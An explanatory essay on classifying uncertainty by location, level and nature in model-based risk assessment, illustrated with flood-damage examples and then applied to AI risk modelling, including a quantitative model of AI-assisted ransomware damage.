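# Classifying uncertainty by location when there is no agreed model of AI risk

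## What does it mean to say where an uncertainty lies?

Uncertainty classification sorts the doubts about a scientific assessment into kinds. Governments commission such assessments when they have to decide something before all the facts are in, such as how high to build a dyke or whether to release a genetically modified crop. The scientists' estimate can be wrong for different reasons. A gauge may have given a bad reading, the scientists may have left out a cause, or somebody may have framed the question too narrowly. Several schemes distinguish these reasons. An influential one from 2003 sorts uncertainties partly by location, which means the place in the scientists' model where the doubt comes in.

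Analysts assessing a town behind a river dyke might put the chance that the dyke breaches in any given year at 1 in 100, and the damage from a breach at 500 million euros. Multiplying the two gives an expected damage of 5 million euros a year. This calculation is a system model, which is a simplified description of the system under assessment that links causes to effects. It is also a risk model, because it traces how a hazard leads to harm and gives the likelihood and size of that harm. A system model can be a large computer program, a diagram of boxes and arrows, or a single multiplication, as it is here.

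### Why analysts classify uncertainty

The 2003 scheme came from seven researchers in different fields who found they lacked a common vocabulary. In *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) complained that analysts used different words for the same kind of uncertainty and the same word for different kinds, so nobody outside a project could tell what its analysts had done. They hoped shared terms would also help policymakers, who tend to expect certainty from scientists, to trust advice that openly included doubt.

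The other reason for locating uncertainty was to decide how to spend a limited budget. An analyst can pay for better data, better estimates of a model's constants, or a better model, and should know which would improve the answer most. De Moel and Aerts (2011), in *Effect of uncertainty in land use, damage models and inundation depth*, estimated flood damage for the area around Den Bosch in the Netherlands, where the dykes have to withstand a flood that comes once in 1,250 years. They changed one part of the calculation at a time, trying five land-use maps and three damage models and lowering the water depth in steps of five centimetres. The total damage was uncertain by a factor of five to six. The value of the property and the curves that relate water depth to damage each contributed a factor of about two. Water depth mattered much less, although most earlier studies of uncertainty had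 concentrated on the water. A research agency with these results would pay for better damage curves and property values first.

### Location, level and nature

Walker and colleagues define uncertainty broadly, as "any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism", where determinism means knowing everything about the system precisely. This definition includes both missing information and chance. Uncertainty can grow as information accumulates, because research sometimes reveals unsuspected complications.

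Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, objected that social scientists would find the definition's "ideal" problematic, because pursuing it draws attention away from people's tendency to exaggerate or suppress their doubts. That is a fair complaint about a theory of uncertainty, but it matters less for a checklist, where a broad definition helps prevent omissions.

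Within this definition, Walker and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of uncertainty. The location of an uncertainty is where in the model it appears. Its level is where it falls on a scale from near-certainty to ignorance. Its nature is whether it comes from a lack of knowledge or from variability in the world. Doubt about the 1 in 100, for example, is located in a constant of the dyke model. Analysts can express it as a range with probabilities, and longer records would reduce it.

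### The five locations

**Context** covers the framing of the problem and the boundary of the system, including the choice of outcomes of interest, the quantities the analysts want to estimate. The dyke model's outcomes are all in euros. The EU law on floods, *Directive 2007/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), defines flood risk as the probability of a flood combined with its possible consequences for human health, the environment, cultural heritage and economic activity. Whether the town's assessment should include deaths is therefore a context uncertainty. Analysts who get the context wrong may do good work on the wrong question, and Walker and colleagues mention the accusation that expert groups frame problems to suit their own values and tools.

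**The model** itself is a location with two parts, structural and technical. Model structure covers which variables the model has and how they are related. In the dyke model, a breach costs 500 million euros whatever the residents do. *Uncertainty in flood damage estimates and its potential effect on investment decisions* (Wagenaar, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2016) reports that the Meuse flooded the same part of the Netherlands in 1993 and 1995, with about the same water levels, and that the second flood did about 80% less damage to the contents of houses. Whether the model needs a variable for what people learned from the last flood is therefore a structural uncertainty. Several versions of a model may be plausible at once, and possibly none of them is adequate.

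Structural errors are easy to miss because analysts can explore everything else carefully. Walker and Marchau (2003), in *Dealing With Uncertainty in Policy Analysis and Policymaking*, give the example of Schiphol, the main Dutch airport. In 1995 the Dutch parliament capped its traffic at 44 million passengers a year, which was supposed to be enough until at least 2015. The forecasters' model tied passenger numbers to national income, and they ran it with three scenarios for income growth. Through 1999 income grew roughly as in the lowest scenario, yet passenger numbers exceeded the forecast for the highest. The airline KLM had turned Schiphol into a hub for transfer passengers and formed an alliance with Northwest Airlines, and the European Union had opened up the air travel market. The forecasters had varied income growth, which was an input, but the error was in the model's structure.

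The technical part of the model is its implementation on a computer. Software bugs belong here, as do hardware faults such as the one that caused arithmetic errors in early Pentium processors. In the dyke example, someone might type the breach chance into a spreadsheet as 0.001 instead of 0.01 and report half a million euros a year.

**Inputs** are the data that describe the current system and the outside forces that change it. The 500 million euros depends on what stands behind the dyke, which the analysts may have read off an old land-use map. Input errors can be very large. Wagenaar and colleagues report that the standard Dutch damage model estimated 100 million euros of damage for a flood in an unprotected area that actually caused about 30,000 euros. They use the case to illustrate an approach too coarse to capture local elevations and the exact position of buildings, which matter because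 people rarely put valuable things where it floods often.

**Parameters** are a model's constants, which analysts hold fixed within the chosen context. Some, such as pi, have no real uncertainty. Others must be calibrated, meaning that analysts adjust them until the model reproduces past data. The dyke's chance of a breach is one of these, and there is little data to estimate it from. If the true chance is 1 in 100 a year, a fifty-year record will contain no breach about six times in ten. Adding detail to a simple model may correct errors in its structure, but it also adds constants that may remain poorly determined even when the model fits past data well.

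**The model outcome** combines the uncertainty from all the other locations. Suppose the damage from a breach could be anywhere between 200 million and 1 billion euros, a fivefold range at the upper end of what Wagenaar and colleagues found for flood damage estimates. If the yearly chance of a breach is fixed at 1 in 100, the expected yearly damage is between 2 million and 10 million euros. If that chance could also be anything from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, the range widens to between 1 million and 20 million. The two uncertainties multiply here, but in more complicated models they can amplify or dampen each other in ways that are hard to separate. A reinforcement that removed the risk for 4 million euros a year would be well worth the money at the top of the range but not at the bottom. Wagenaar and colleagues found in a real Dutch case that this kind of uncertainty can lead to serious over-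 or under-investment in dykes.

### How deep, and of what kind

Statistical uncertainty is the shallowest level that the scheme records. Analysts can describe it with probabilities, as they do for the measurement error of a river gauge. Under scenario uncertainty, they can list what might happen but cannot say how likely each possibility is, as with the number of houses that people will build behind the dyke by 2050. Under recognised ignorance, analysts know that they understand the mechanism too poorly to write sensible scenarios. This would be the case if a drought longer than any on record dried out the soil under the dyke, and no engineer knew how such soil behaves when the river rises again. Total ignorance is deeper still, and analysts cannot record it because they do not know that they do not know.

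By "uncertainty", natural scientists usually mean statistical uncertainty. Walker and colleagues warn that analysts who report only statistical ranges are assuming that the relationships in their model are roughly right. A careful range for the chance of a breach is of little use if the model omits the main way in which dykes fail.

The nature of an uncertainty can be variability or lack of knowledge, and the standard illustration is a coin. Someone who tosses a fair coin knows the odds but cannot predict the next toss, which is variability. If the coin is bent and nobody knows how much, there is also a lack of knowledge, which more tosses will reduce. The distinction matters in flood work. Real houses differ from the average house, but these differences cancel out when a flood hits thousands of houses. An error in the estimated average does not cancel out, which is why Wagenaar and colleagues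 regard lack of knowledge as the main problem in large floods.

### Filling in the matrix

The uncertainty matrix of Walker and colleagues is a table with the locations as rows and the levels and natures as columns. The analyst goes through the model row by row, writes down each uncertainty and marks how deep it is and where it comes from. One location can hold uncertainties at several levels at the same time. For the dyke, an analyst might end up with this:

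| Location | Statistical uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Recognised ignorance | Lack of knowledge | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | | Whether to count deaths as well as euros | | x | |
| Model structure | | Whether residents prepare better after a first flood | How the dyke behaves after an unprecedented drought | x | |
| Model technical | | | Undiscovered errors in the spreadsheet | x | |
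| Inputs | Value of the buildings there today | Houses built by 2050 | | x | x |
| Parameters | Breach chance, estimated from a short record | | | x | |
| Outcome | Spread of the yearly figure | Different figures for different framings and housing plans | Effect of the unknown soil behaviour | x | x |

An uncertainty's place in the matrix does not show how important it is. Ignorance about a minor component may be harmless, so the analyst still has to test how much each entry affects the result. The entries also go out of date as knowledge and circumstances change.

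Some of the placements are debatable. Whether to count deaths is a question of values more than of knowledge, so it fits poorly under "lack of knowledge". Thompson and Warmink (2017), in *Natural Hazard Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis*, borrow a longer list of natures that includes decision uncertainty, for disputes over what to value, and linguistic uncertainty, for vague terms. They fill in a matrix for wildfires and the mudslides that can follow them. The frequency of lightning strikes that start fires goes under inputs, as variability with known statistics. The equations for fire spread go under model structure, at the scenario level. The role of ash in setting off a mudslide, which scientists hardly understand, goes under context as recognised ignorance, though another analyst might well have called it structural.

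Thompson and Warmink also want each uncertainty to have exactly one location, one level and one nature. If an entry seems to belong to both context and structure, the analyst should split it in two and classify each part. They offer decision trees for this, adapted from *Identification and classification of uncertainties in the application of environmental models* (2010). For instance, the analyst asks whether the uncertainty falls inside the model's boundary and, if it does not, classifies it under context. They admit that the borders between classes are difficult in practice, partly because Walker and colleagues mention the system boundary in their original definitions of both context and model structure.

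### The modeller's point of view

Walker and colleagues deliberately wrote their 2003 scheme from the viewpoint of the people who build models and report the results. It leaves out the further doubts a policymaker has, above all about how to weigh outcomes against each other, such as how much money a lower risk of drowning is worth. Norton and colleagues counted the scheme's precision about location as an advantage, but thought it missed some of the most important uncertainties, which arise before anyone runs a model or after the results are in. Walker seems to have moved some way towards this view. *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, Walker's 2011 farewell lecture at Delft University of Technology, lists the locations as external forces, the system model, the outcomes, and the weights that policymakers and others give to those outcomes.

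The 2003 paper also contained no real application, which was left to later work. Norton and colleagues complained that a classification without methods for following up its entries was of limited practical use. Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues replied in *Response to “To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined”* (2006) that the matrix was mainly for reflection and communication, so that analysts would not overlook a key uncertainty. By then the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had built it into guidance that its staff used regularly. Others had tried it in expert interviews about the risks of genetically modified crops. The experts' opinions about the uncertainties varied widely, and the categories were so broad that it was hard to tell whether the experts really disagreed or just understood the terms differently. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues suggest asking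 experts to justify their answers, which they think only partly solves the problem.

Analysts use roughly the same model for floods. De Moel and Aerts point out that official methods in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Germany differ in detail but all combine the depth of the water with the things in its way, their value and their vulnerability to water. There is no such agreed model for catastrophic AI risk, for example the risk that AI systems help someone kill large numbers of people or end up outside anyone's control. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on which form of model suits which class of AI risk, and that analysts cannot check such models against past catastrophes as they can check flood models against flood records. Experts also disagree about the structure of the scenarios,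 as well as the numbers. So it is unclear whose context, structure, inputs and parameters an analyst would be classifying.

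## Why do the location categories need a model?

Analysts cannot list the parameters of a risk until they agree on how to model it, because a parameter is part of a model. So is nearly everything else that the location dimension covers. Walker and colleagues define location as the place where uncertainty appears "within the whole model complex", and in the heading above that definition they add that locations are "identified by the logic of the model formulation". They expect the locations to differ from one system model to the next. Walker and Marchau expressed a similar reservation when they introduced the scheme in an editorial. They wrote that every typology of uncertainties depends on a context, and that the context of this one is model-based advice to policymakers.

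Krayer von Krauss (2006), in *Uncertainty in policy relevant sciences*, explains the location of uncertainty with a map. A fifteenth-century European mapmaker would have drawn Europe fairly accurately and, because of the spice trade, probably much of Asia too. America would have been badly wrong or missing, so we can point to it as the location of a large uncertainty. But we know to point there because we have seen later maps. A mapmaker who drew only sea west of Ireland could not have pointed to America, and could at most have marked the ocean as doubtful.

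### One doubt in three formulas

A general way to write a system model is y = f(x, θ). Here y is the outcome of interest, x stands for the inputs, θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for the parameters, and f is the rule that turns them into the outcome, which is the model's structure. For the town behind the dyke, the input is the damage D from a breach, the parameter is the yearly chance p of a breach, and the rule is multiplication:

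y = p × D = 0.01 × 500 million = 5 million euros a year

Now suppose that the town has sirens, and that people who hear them carry their furniture upstairs and drive their cars away. If w is the share of the damage that warnings prevent, the formula becomes:

y = p × D × (1 − w)

With w = 0.4, the estimate falls from 5 million to 3 million euros a year.

Two analysts might have the same evidence that warnings prevent between none and half of the damage. One uses the plain formula, which has no symbol for warnings, so this analyst can only doubt whether the formula has the right variables and records the uncertainty under model structure. The other uses the warning formula, gives w a range from 0 to 0.5, gets an estimate between 2.5 and 5 million euros, and treats the uncertainty as being about a parameter. The plain formula is the warning formula with w fixed at zero, so the first analyst's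 possible structural error is a possible wrong value of w in the warning formula.

A third analyst who wants to know why warnings work might replace w with two quantities: the share a of households that act on a warning, and the share h of its damage that each of those households avoids. If half of the households act and each avoids 80% of its damage, then w is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the estimate is still 3 million. But w is no longer a parameter, because the analyst now calculates it from a and h.

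| Formula for yearly damage | Where the doubt about warnings lies |
|---|---|
| p × D | Model structure: a variable may be missing |
| p × D × (1 − w) | Parameter: the value of w |
| p × D × (1 − a × h) | Two parameters: how many households act, and how much each one saves |

The 500 million euros can also change roles. If an analyst calculates D from 10,000 houses behind the dyke, worth 200,000 euros each, and a flood that destroys a quarter of their value, then D is a result, the number of houses is an input, and the quarter is a parameter. So "input", "parameter" and "structure" name roles in a formula, and rewriting the formula doesn't change what people know about houses and sirens.

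The difference between a quantity and a cause isn't enough to locate a doubt without a formula. Whether warnings reduce damage is a question about a cause, but it is also a question about a quantity, like what the houses are worth, because it amounts to whether w is greater than zero. Doubts that nobody can put a number on, such as how the dyke would behave after an unprecedented drought, are harder to treat this way. Even so, an analyst could add an unknown extra chance of a breach, q, and write y = (p + q) × D. The doubt would then lie in a parameter, but the analyst would have no idea what value to give it. Rewriting a model can therefore move a doubt from structure to parameters without reducing its level, because location depends on the model while level depends mostly on what people know.

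### Doubts that changed places in practice

Walker and Marchau's account of Schiphol airport includes figures that show how much this can matter. The share of passengers who were only changing planes there rose from 27% in 1990 to 43% in 1998. The forecasters relied on national income, and their model had no place for such a change. Suppose they had instead written the total as the number of local passengers divided by (1 − s), where s is the transfer share. At 27%, every 100 local passengers come with 37 who change planes, and at 43% they come with 75, so the total would have grown by 28% without any extra local passengers. In that model s is an input, and the forecasters could have varied it as they varied income, though they would still have had to think of including it.

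In an example from Thompson and Warmink's work on wildfires and mudslides, the chance of a mudslide depends on how far plants have grown back between the fire and the next storm. If modellers represent the regrowth directly, uncertainty about how it works is structural. In longer-term studies, they can also use a single recovery rate, which is a parameter with a range of values. Thompson and Warmink say that how analysts classify location depends very much on the scope of their analysis.

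Walker and colleagues also recognised this in their 2003 paper. Modellers can use a mathematical function to describe how extreme rainfall varies over time and space, and they may treat that function as part of the model or as an input to it. Walker and colleagues accept either location, structure or input. Scenarios can also fall in either location, since an analyst can express one as a different model, as different input data, or as both.

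This relativity causes no problems within one project, where everybody works with the same formula. There, a decision tree like the one in *Identification and classification of uncertainties in the application of environmental models* can help two people reach the same answer. If they use different models, they can follow the same tree correctly and still reach different answers. For example, one would have to say that warnings fall inside the model's boundary, and the other that they fall outside it.

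### What each location loses without a model

Of the location categories, context loses the least without a model. The town's councillors can argue about whether to count deaths before anyone has calculated anything. But context also covers the boundary of the system, and without a model nobody can say what the analysts have left out. Thompson and Warmink tie context to the model more closely. Their examples include the choice between a two-dimensional and a three-dimensional model, and nobody can be unsure about that choice without a model in mind.

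Model structure is harder to keep as a category without a model. Walker and colleagues trace structural uncertainty to a lack of understanding of the system, and people can lack that understanding whether or not they have modelled the system. But if any lack of understanding counts as structural, almost every doubt about an unfamiliar risk falls into this category, and it no longer separates one kind of doubt from another. With a formula, the analyst can be more specific, for example by saying that damage may depend on warnings as well as on water. Technical uncertainty disappears without a model, because there is no program that could contain a bug.

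Walker and colleagues draw an input as whatever crosses the boundary of the system, so without a boundary there are no inputs. They also divide inputs by whether the decision-maker controls them. The town's spending on sirens is a controllable input if the analysts have linked it to w, but in the plain formula it is not an input at all. Norton and colleagues similarly argued that controllability belongs to a model and its inputs jointly, since an input gives nobody control if the model does not connect it to the outcome.

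A parameter is constant only within a chosen context. An analyst who looks ten years ahead can treat the 1 in 100 chance of a breach as fixed, but one who looks ahead to 2100 may expect the river to carry more water every decade, and will have to make that chance a variable. Walker and colleagues list gravity as a fixed parameter at any particular place on earth, but it is a variable for somebody calculating the orbit of a satellite. Calibration also needs a model, because without one there are no results to compare with past data.

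The remaining location is the outcome, where uncertainties from the other locations accumulate. An engineer with thirty years on the river might say, without giving reasons, that floods will cost the town between 1 and 20 million euros a year. The engineer may well be right, and the range does express uncertainty about the outcome. But without a model, the range can't be divided among the other locations, so nobody can tell whether better land-use maps or a longer record of breaches would narrow it. Finding out which data would help is one of the main reasons for classifying uncertainty by location.

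### Before the model, after it, and between its parts

Norton and colleagues gave examples of doubts they thought the scheme missed. Before modelling starts, somebody has to turn a goal into a criterion, and the criterion into observable quantities. The council wants a safe town, and the analysts translate this into low expected damage, then into euros for buildings and furniture. Either step may lose something the council cared about. After modelling, somebody has to combine the preferences of the people affected, for instance through a cost-benefit analysis, and there are different ways to do that too.

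Krayer von Krauss and colleagues answered that the scheme does cover the translation of goals into numbers. Analysts who replace a description in words with a formula assume that the two are equivalent, and a doubt about that assumption is a doubt about model structure. This answer works once there is a formula to compare with the goal. While the council and its engineers are still arguing about what a safe town would be, there is no model structure to doubt, though their doubt might count as context. The answer also does not deal with preferences, since the warning formula gives 3 million euros a year whether the council thinks that is a lot or a little.

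Norton and colleagues also objected that the scheme overlooks how uncertainties interact. They interact even in the warning formula. If w rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the estimate falls by half a million euros when the chance of a breach is 1 in 100, but by a million when it is 1 in 50. So the amount of uncertainty that comes from w depends on the chance of a breach.

It can also be impossible to tell which location contains an error. Suppose a flood causes 300 million euros of damage in a town with sirens. The potential damage could have been 500 million, with warnings preventing 40% of it, or 600 million, with warnings preventing 50%. It could also have been 300 million, with everyone ignoring the sirens. The damage record alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an input or a parameter is wrong.

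An error in a model's structure can also be hidden in its parameter values. Norton and colleagues mention models that relate rainfall to river flow, where an analyst has to realise that melting snow may contribute. An analyst who overlooks the snow might calibrate the model on spring floods and get a constant that overstates how much rain runs off the ground. The model would fit the recorded spring floods but overestimate floods after a winter without snow.

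Krayer von Krauss and colleagues accepted that uncertainties interact. In their reply, they also suggested that the doubt created by applying a model beyond tested conditions could affect its structure, inputs, parameters and therefore its outcomes. Thompson and Warmink, who want every uncertainty to have exactly one location, would have to split this doubt. Either way, the interactions limit how well analysts can measure the uncertainty at each location, but the locations still have meaning. Analysts also need a model to notice the interactions at all. Without the warning formula, for example, nobody would know that D and w can stand in for each other.

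### How much of a model does it take?

The best reply to this is that Walker and colleagues require very little of a model. They accept a diagram of lines and boxes, and the lines can stand for relationships "varying from facts to beliefs". They do not require agreement on the model either. Their structure category has room for rival formulations, and they want analysts to include reasonable alternative framings of the problem. They recommend using the matrix while people are still framing the problem and building the model. On this view, analysts can use the scheme to record a lack of agreed models.

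The claim that location presupposes a model could mean that there must be a computer model, that someone must have made a conceptual model explicit, or that the people concerned must share a model. How far the reply succeeds depends on which meaning applies.

The reply shows that the location categories don't require a computer model. A single multiplication has a structure, an input and a parameter, and so does a rough sketch once somebody has labelled it.

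Classifying uncertainties by location requires an explicit conceptual model, which can be a diagram of boxes and lines. Krayer von Krauss needed one when interviewing seven experts about canola (a kind of oilseed rape) that had been genetically modified to survive a weedkiller. The US Department of Agriculture had concluded that the crop would not harm farming practices. Before asking where the uncertainties lay, Krayer von Krauss drew a diagram of the causal claims in the department's report, with arrows from the planting of the crop to the possible damage. The experts could then say what was missing. One wanted to add that seed lots were becoming contaminated with genes for resistance to other weedkillers. Another thought that the crop might be so profitable that farmers would grow more canola, which needs more chemicals than cereals do.

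Krayer von Krauss had decided beforehand to treat disagreement with the diagram as uncertainty about model structure. Yet the study's conclusions list the contaminated seed among the matters outside the scope of the official assessment, which sounds more like uncertainty about context. So the diagram did not settle where every uncertainty belonged, but it gave the experts something definite to disagree with, and making it took only a written report. A later study by Krayer von Krauss looked at why genes inserted into plants sometimes stop working. Two experts in that study showed exactly where they disagreed with the diagram by asking for one ellipse to be split into two, with a new arrow leading to one of them.

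People can also use the matrix before they have a diagram, as Walker and colleagues recommend, but it then works as a list of prompts. They build a conceptual model by answering what the boundary is, which variables matter and what drives them. The location categories do need a model, but building one this way takes little effort.

The need for a shared model is more serious. An analyst working alone can fill in a matrix for a private model without anyone's agreement. Two analysts with rival formulas can also share the structure row, writing "with or without warnings?" in it, as long as the formulas have the same boundary and outcome, so that both understand the question in the same way. The other rows are harder to share. The parameter w exists in only one of the formulas, and even D may mean different things. The analyst with the plain formula may take it from past floods in towns that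 had warnings, while the other needs the damage that would occur without them. The analysts would need a separate set of parameters and inputs for each formula. If they decide that neither formula is adequate, they can record that too, but then it is unclear where any of their other entries belong.

Comparing people's uncertainties is harder still. Suppose the two analysts each send the council a completed matrix. One lists warnings under structure, at the scenario level, as something that may or may not matter. The other lists them under parameters, with a statistical range. A councillor comparing the two would probably conclude that the analysts disagree about warnings, although they have the same evidence. Conversely, if two people each entered one poorly known constant under parameters, the councillor would not see that the constants belong to unrelated accounts of how floods do harm.

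Walker and colleagues do not say that people must share a model, but they wanted the scheme to improve communication, and despite their reply, people still need a shared model for that purpose. Krayer von Krauss's experts had one because they all started from the same diagram. Most of them accepted it as complete, though seeing a finished diagram may have made them more likely to do so.

In the 2011 lecture, Walker quotes a definition of deep uncertainty from colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By this definition, uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right models, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Under deep uncertainty about models, each party to a dispute over dykes or AI can still locate the doubts in its own model, but "parameter" may refer to different things in different parties'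 matrices.

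## How far has AI risk modelling got, and does the scheme work there?

AI risk has no standard model yet. If it had one, as flood risk more or less does, analysts could avoid most of these difficulties. Modellers have made much more progress on some AI risks than on others, and for cybercrime they have done enough for an analyst to fill in every row of the uncertainty matrix.

### What specialists agree on

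Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. They report no consensus on which form of model suits which AI risk, or on what the state of the art is. If two groups model the same scenario in different forms, their results are hard to compare. Modellers also disagree about how much detail to include, and people at the workshop doubted whether the available data could support complicated models.

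Most modellers accept that, for many questions, a model should follow a chain of causes from a hazard to a harm. The workshop also leaned towards keeping several models instead of looking for a single best one.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of managing the risks of advanced AI systems and sorts them into three types: a lack of consensus among scientists or engineers, a clash between AI and established risk management, and poor implementation of agreed practice. Three of the problems concern modelling and measuring risk. The reviewers put how to make risk models comprehensive, and how to capture the ways risks depend on each other, under lack of consensus. They put how to combine different kinds of evidence, and how to present the estimates, under the clash with established practice. So in the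 reviewers' view, the scientific disagreement is mainly about what a model should contain, which in the matrix means context and model structure. The classifications are their own judgements, though, and they warn that a topic with few listed problems may be one that people have hardly explored.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, had already called the modelling of advanced AI risks fragmented and "still in its infancy". They found that most researchers either built scenarios or estimated risks, without connecting the two. AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, without assessing who or what those capabilities could harm.

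These three accounts are not independent. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that builds AI risk models, is an author of all three. Researchers also tend to conclude that their field needs more research. But one generally accepted model would refute the accounts, and Jackson and colleagues, who reviewed five research traditions from nuclear safety to cybersecurity, found none of the five sufficient on its own.

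### Trees and networks

Modellers choose between forms such as fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". For the town behind the dyke, the unwanted event is a breach. The dyke could give way because the water rises over the top, or because the soil underneath weakens and the repair crew arrives too late. If the yearly chance of weak soil is 1% and the crew is late half the time, the chance of a breach by the soil route is 0.5%. If the yearly chance of the water rising over the top is also 0.5% and the two routes are independent, the total chance of a breach is just under 1%, close to the 1 in 100 that the town's analysts used.

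An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, such as the breach, and branches on whether the sirens work and then on whether people respond. Each branch has a probability and leads to a different amount of damage. In an example by Touzet and colleagues, the starting event is the release, without enough safeguards, of an AI model that is very good at writing fraudulent messages. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether defences detect the attacks and whether vital infrastructure fails, and the results range from minor disruption to widespread power cuts.

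American nuclear regulators published the first large study to use both fault trees and event trees in 1975. Jackson and colleagues point out that this approach assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system may fail in advance, and that general-purpose AI systems fit this assumption poorly.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which circles stand for variables and arrows show which variables influence which. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. This makes it easier to represent a shared cause. Suppose that a fraud takes two steps, and that the criminals' AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each step succeeds 80% of the time with a strong system and 20% with a weak one. On average each step succeeds half the time, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 25% for the whole fraud. But the criminals use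 the same system for both steps, so the fraud succeeds 64% of the time if the system is strong and 4% if it is weak, which averages to 34%.

In the network, the strength of the AI system is a variable with an arrow to each step, so the analyst gets 34%. An analyst with a tree can reach the same figure by using the probability that the second step succeeds given that the first has. This is 68%, because success at the first step suggests that the system is strong. If another analyst simply multiplies the averages, doubt about whether the steps are related counts as uncertainty about model structure. In the network, the same doubt is about the numbers in a table, which are parameters. So the form of the model can determine where the uncertainty is located, as the formula did for flood warnings.

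Networks have their own drawbacks. A variable with five yes-or-no influences needs a table with 32 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. The numbers in these tables usually have to come from experts. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, such as criminals and defenders changing their methods in response to each other. Jackson and colleagues note that even a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, which is a practical reason to keep models small.

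### "State of the art" in European law

Companies now have legal reasons to model AI risks, although no one has settled how to do it. The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers of the most advanced AI models, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out what these duties involve. Under Measure 3.3, companies that sign the Code commit to "systemic risk modelling" of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Jackson and colleagues report that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

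According to Ziosi and colleagues, a signatory may also present its results in any adequate format, such as a score, a table of likelihood against impact or a probability distribution. One company could therefore rate a risk "moderate" while another gave a percentage and an amount in euros. Even if both had done careful work, a regulator would have trouble telling whether they disagreed about the risk or had modelled different things.

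California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, fixes more of the context. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This settles which outcomes matter, a question the councillors of the town behind the dyke still had to argue about. But the law largely leaves open how companies should assess the risk, so they have to choose a model structure themselves.

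### A formula for cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks, ranging from mass email fraud to espionage by states. Each model covers a scenario defined by the type of attacker, the target and the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general approach, and its example categories alone would give 560 combinations. To narrow these down, the modellers favoured common, realistic attacks in which they expected AI to make a difference.

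Each model estimates yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, which adds up to $20 million a year. If AI raised these figures to 110 groups, 25 attempts, 8% and $250,000, the total would almost triple to $55 million, even though no single factor doubled.

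In these models, an attack succeeds only if each of its steps does, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances for each step. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods grouped under 14 aims. They used crime reports and case studies to estimate the factors for a world with little or no help from AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

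They then had to estimate how AI changes the factors, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. They used two sets of test tasks for AI systems. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws. They asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

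The model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock up a firm's data and demand money, has ten factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight models, they used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

In the final step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and calculates the yearly damage. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. On the ransomware model, where they could compare human experts with simulated ones, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage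 was in places more than ten times as large.

### The five locations, filled in

Here is what the location categories look like for the ransomware model:

| Location | What is uncertain | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Whether dollars capture the harm, and which other attacks this scenario can stand for | Scenario uncertainty |
| Context | New kinds of attack that only AI makes possible | Recognised ignorance |
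| Model structure | Whether defenders adapt, whether better odds attract more criminals, whether a step can half succeed | Scenario uncertainty |
| Model technical | Undiscovered errors in the code that fits the experts' ranges and runs the simulation | Recognised ignorance |
| Inputs | Records of past attacks | Statistical uncertainty, where the records are good enough |
| Inputs | Which test tasks future AI systems will solve | Scenario uncertainty |
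| Parameters | The values that experts expect for the factors at each level of AI capability | Statistical uncertainty |
| Outcome | The spread of the estimated yearly damage | Statistical uncertainty, if the structure is right |

Murray and colleagues use "parameter" for anything they estimate, including the number of attackers. The scheme of Walker and colleagues separates parameters from inputs, which come from outside the model's boundary. Records of past crime and an AI system's test results are therefore inputs. The numbers that turn a test result into a chance of success are parameters, because they belong to the model and stay fixed when the analyst runs it for a different AI system.

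The scheme puts doubts about how the steps of an attack relate to one another under model structure. Jackson and colleagues complain that most current risk models assume independent parameters, which analysts can rarely justify. The model here multiplies the probabilities of the steps without assuming that they are independent, because Murray and colleagues asked for the chance of each step given that the attacker had succeeded at the previous one and had an AI system of a given strength. This method gave the 34% in the fraud example. It ignores the steps before the previous one, which makes no difference if nobody can pass a step without having passed all the earlier ones. Real attackers may take the steps in a different order or repeat some of them, so a doubt about structure remains.

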